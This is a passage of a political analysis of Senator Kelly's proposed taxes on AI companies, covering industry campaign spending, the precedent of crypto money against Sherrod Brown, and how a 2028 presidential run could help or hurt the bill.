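Even very high public support doesn't guarantee enough votes in the Senate. In April 2013, about 90 percent of Americans told pollsters they favored background checks for more gun buyers, but a bipartisan proposal to require them got 54 votes, short of the 60 it needed. Senators from rural states knew that opponents of the proposal were more likely than its supporters to choose a candidate on that issue alone.

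Technology taxes have a similar imbalance. Suppose Kelly's taxes cost ten companies $2 billion a year each. The $20 billion raised would average about $120 a year for each of the country's roughly 165 million workers, most of whom would never collect any because they wouldn't lose their jobs. Few voters would write to a senator about that, but each company would have good reason to spend tens of millions of dollars to stop the bill.

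### The industry's campaign money

AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on politics before Kelly introduced his bill. Leading the Future, a political action committee that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who want light national rules for AI in place of separate state laws. Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump.

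The industry isn't united. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates in both parties who favor stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the Public First effort, also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which praised Kelly's roadmap in 2025. But groups that want safety rules don't necessarily support new taxes, and Anthropic would have to pay at least one of Kelly's proposed taxes if the bill covered it.

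Both sides have campaigned mainly on regulation. A serious attempt to pass Kelly's taxes might bring them closer together, because a company that welcomes safety testing can still object to paying for every 10 kilobytes its models produce. It would also bring Alphabet, Amazon and Meta into the debate because of the tax on advertising.

The cryptocurrency industry has already shown how this kind of spending can affect Congress. In 2024, its main political committee, Fairshake, and allied groups spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had been skeptical of cryptocurrency. Brown lost. The next year, 18 Senate Democrats voted for a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Some supported it on its merits, but all of them knew that Brown had lost after the industry spent heavily against him.

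Brown beat Husted in November 2026 and returned to the Senate. His win weakens the idea that a rich industry can end the career of anyone who opposes it, though he ran in a very good year for Democrats. Senators who face voters in 2028 can't count on another year like that, and they may decide that a bill with no chance of becoming law isn't worth making enemies for.

### Kelly's possible presidential campaign

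Roll Call described Kelly as "a much-discussed 2028 presidential hopeful" in its report on the bill. A presidential campaign could do more for the bill than Kelly can do in the Senate before then. He would have months to explain it to voters, and other candidates would have to say whether they agreed with it. Several of the endorsers would also help him in a Democratic primary, particularly Weingarten, whose union has members in every state.

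Kelly's presidential ambitions could make it harder to attract cosponsors. Democratic senators who are considering their own campaigns have little reason to cosponsor a rival's main economic proposal, and Republicans have even less reason to give a possible nominee a bipartisan success. Competition among Democrats may partly explain why their rival plans have multiplied, although most came before Kelly's bill.

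Kelly's Senate seat is also up for election in 2028, in a state that Trump won in 2024. Arizona voters have elected him twice as a moderate, and a large tax on technology companies isn't obviously moderate. The state has a lot to gain from the industry, with huge chip factories under construction in Phoenix and many data centers nearby. Kelly helped write the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, so he can reasonably claim that he wants the industry to grow. His opponents would argue that he is now taxing the companies that buy the chips.

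If a Democrat who supports the plan won the presidency in 2028 and the party kept both chambers, Congress could pass the taxes and most of the spending through reconciliation in 2029. By then lawmakers would have more than two further years of evidence on whether AI is taking jobs. They would also know much better which AI companies make a profit, and so whether an excess profits tax could pay for the fund without a tax on usage.
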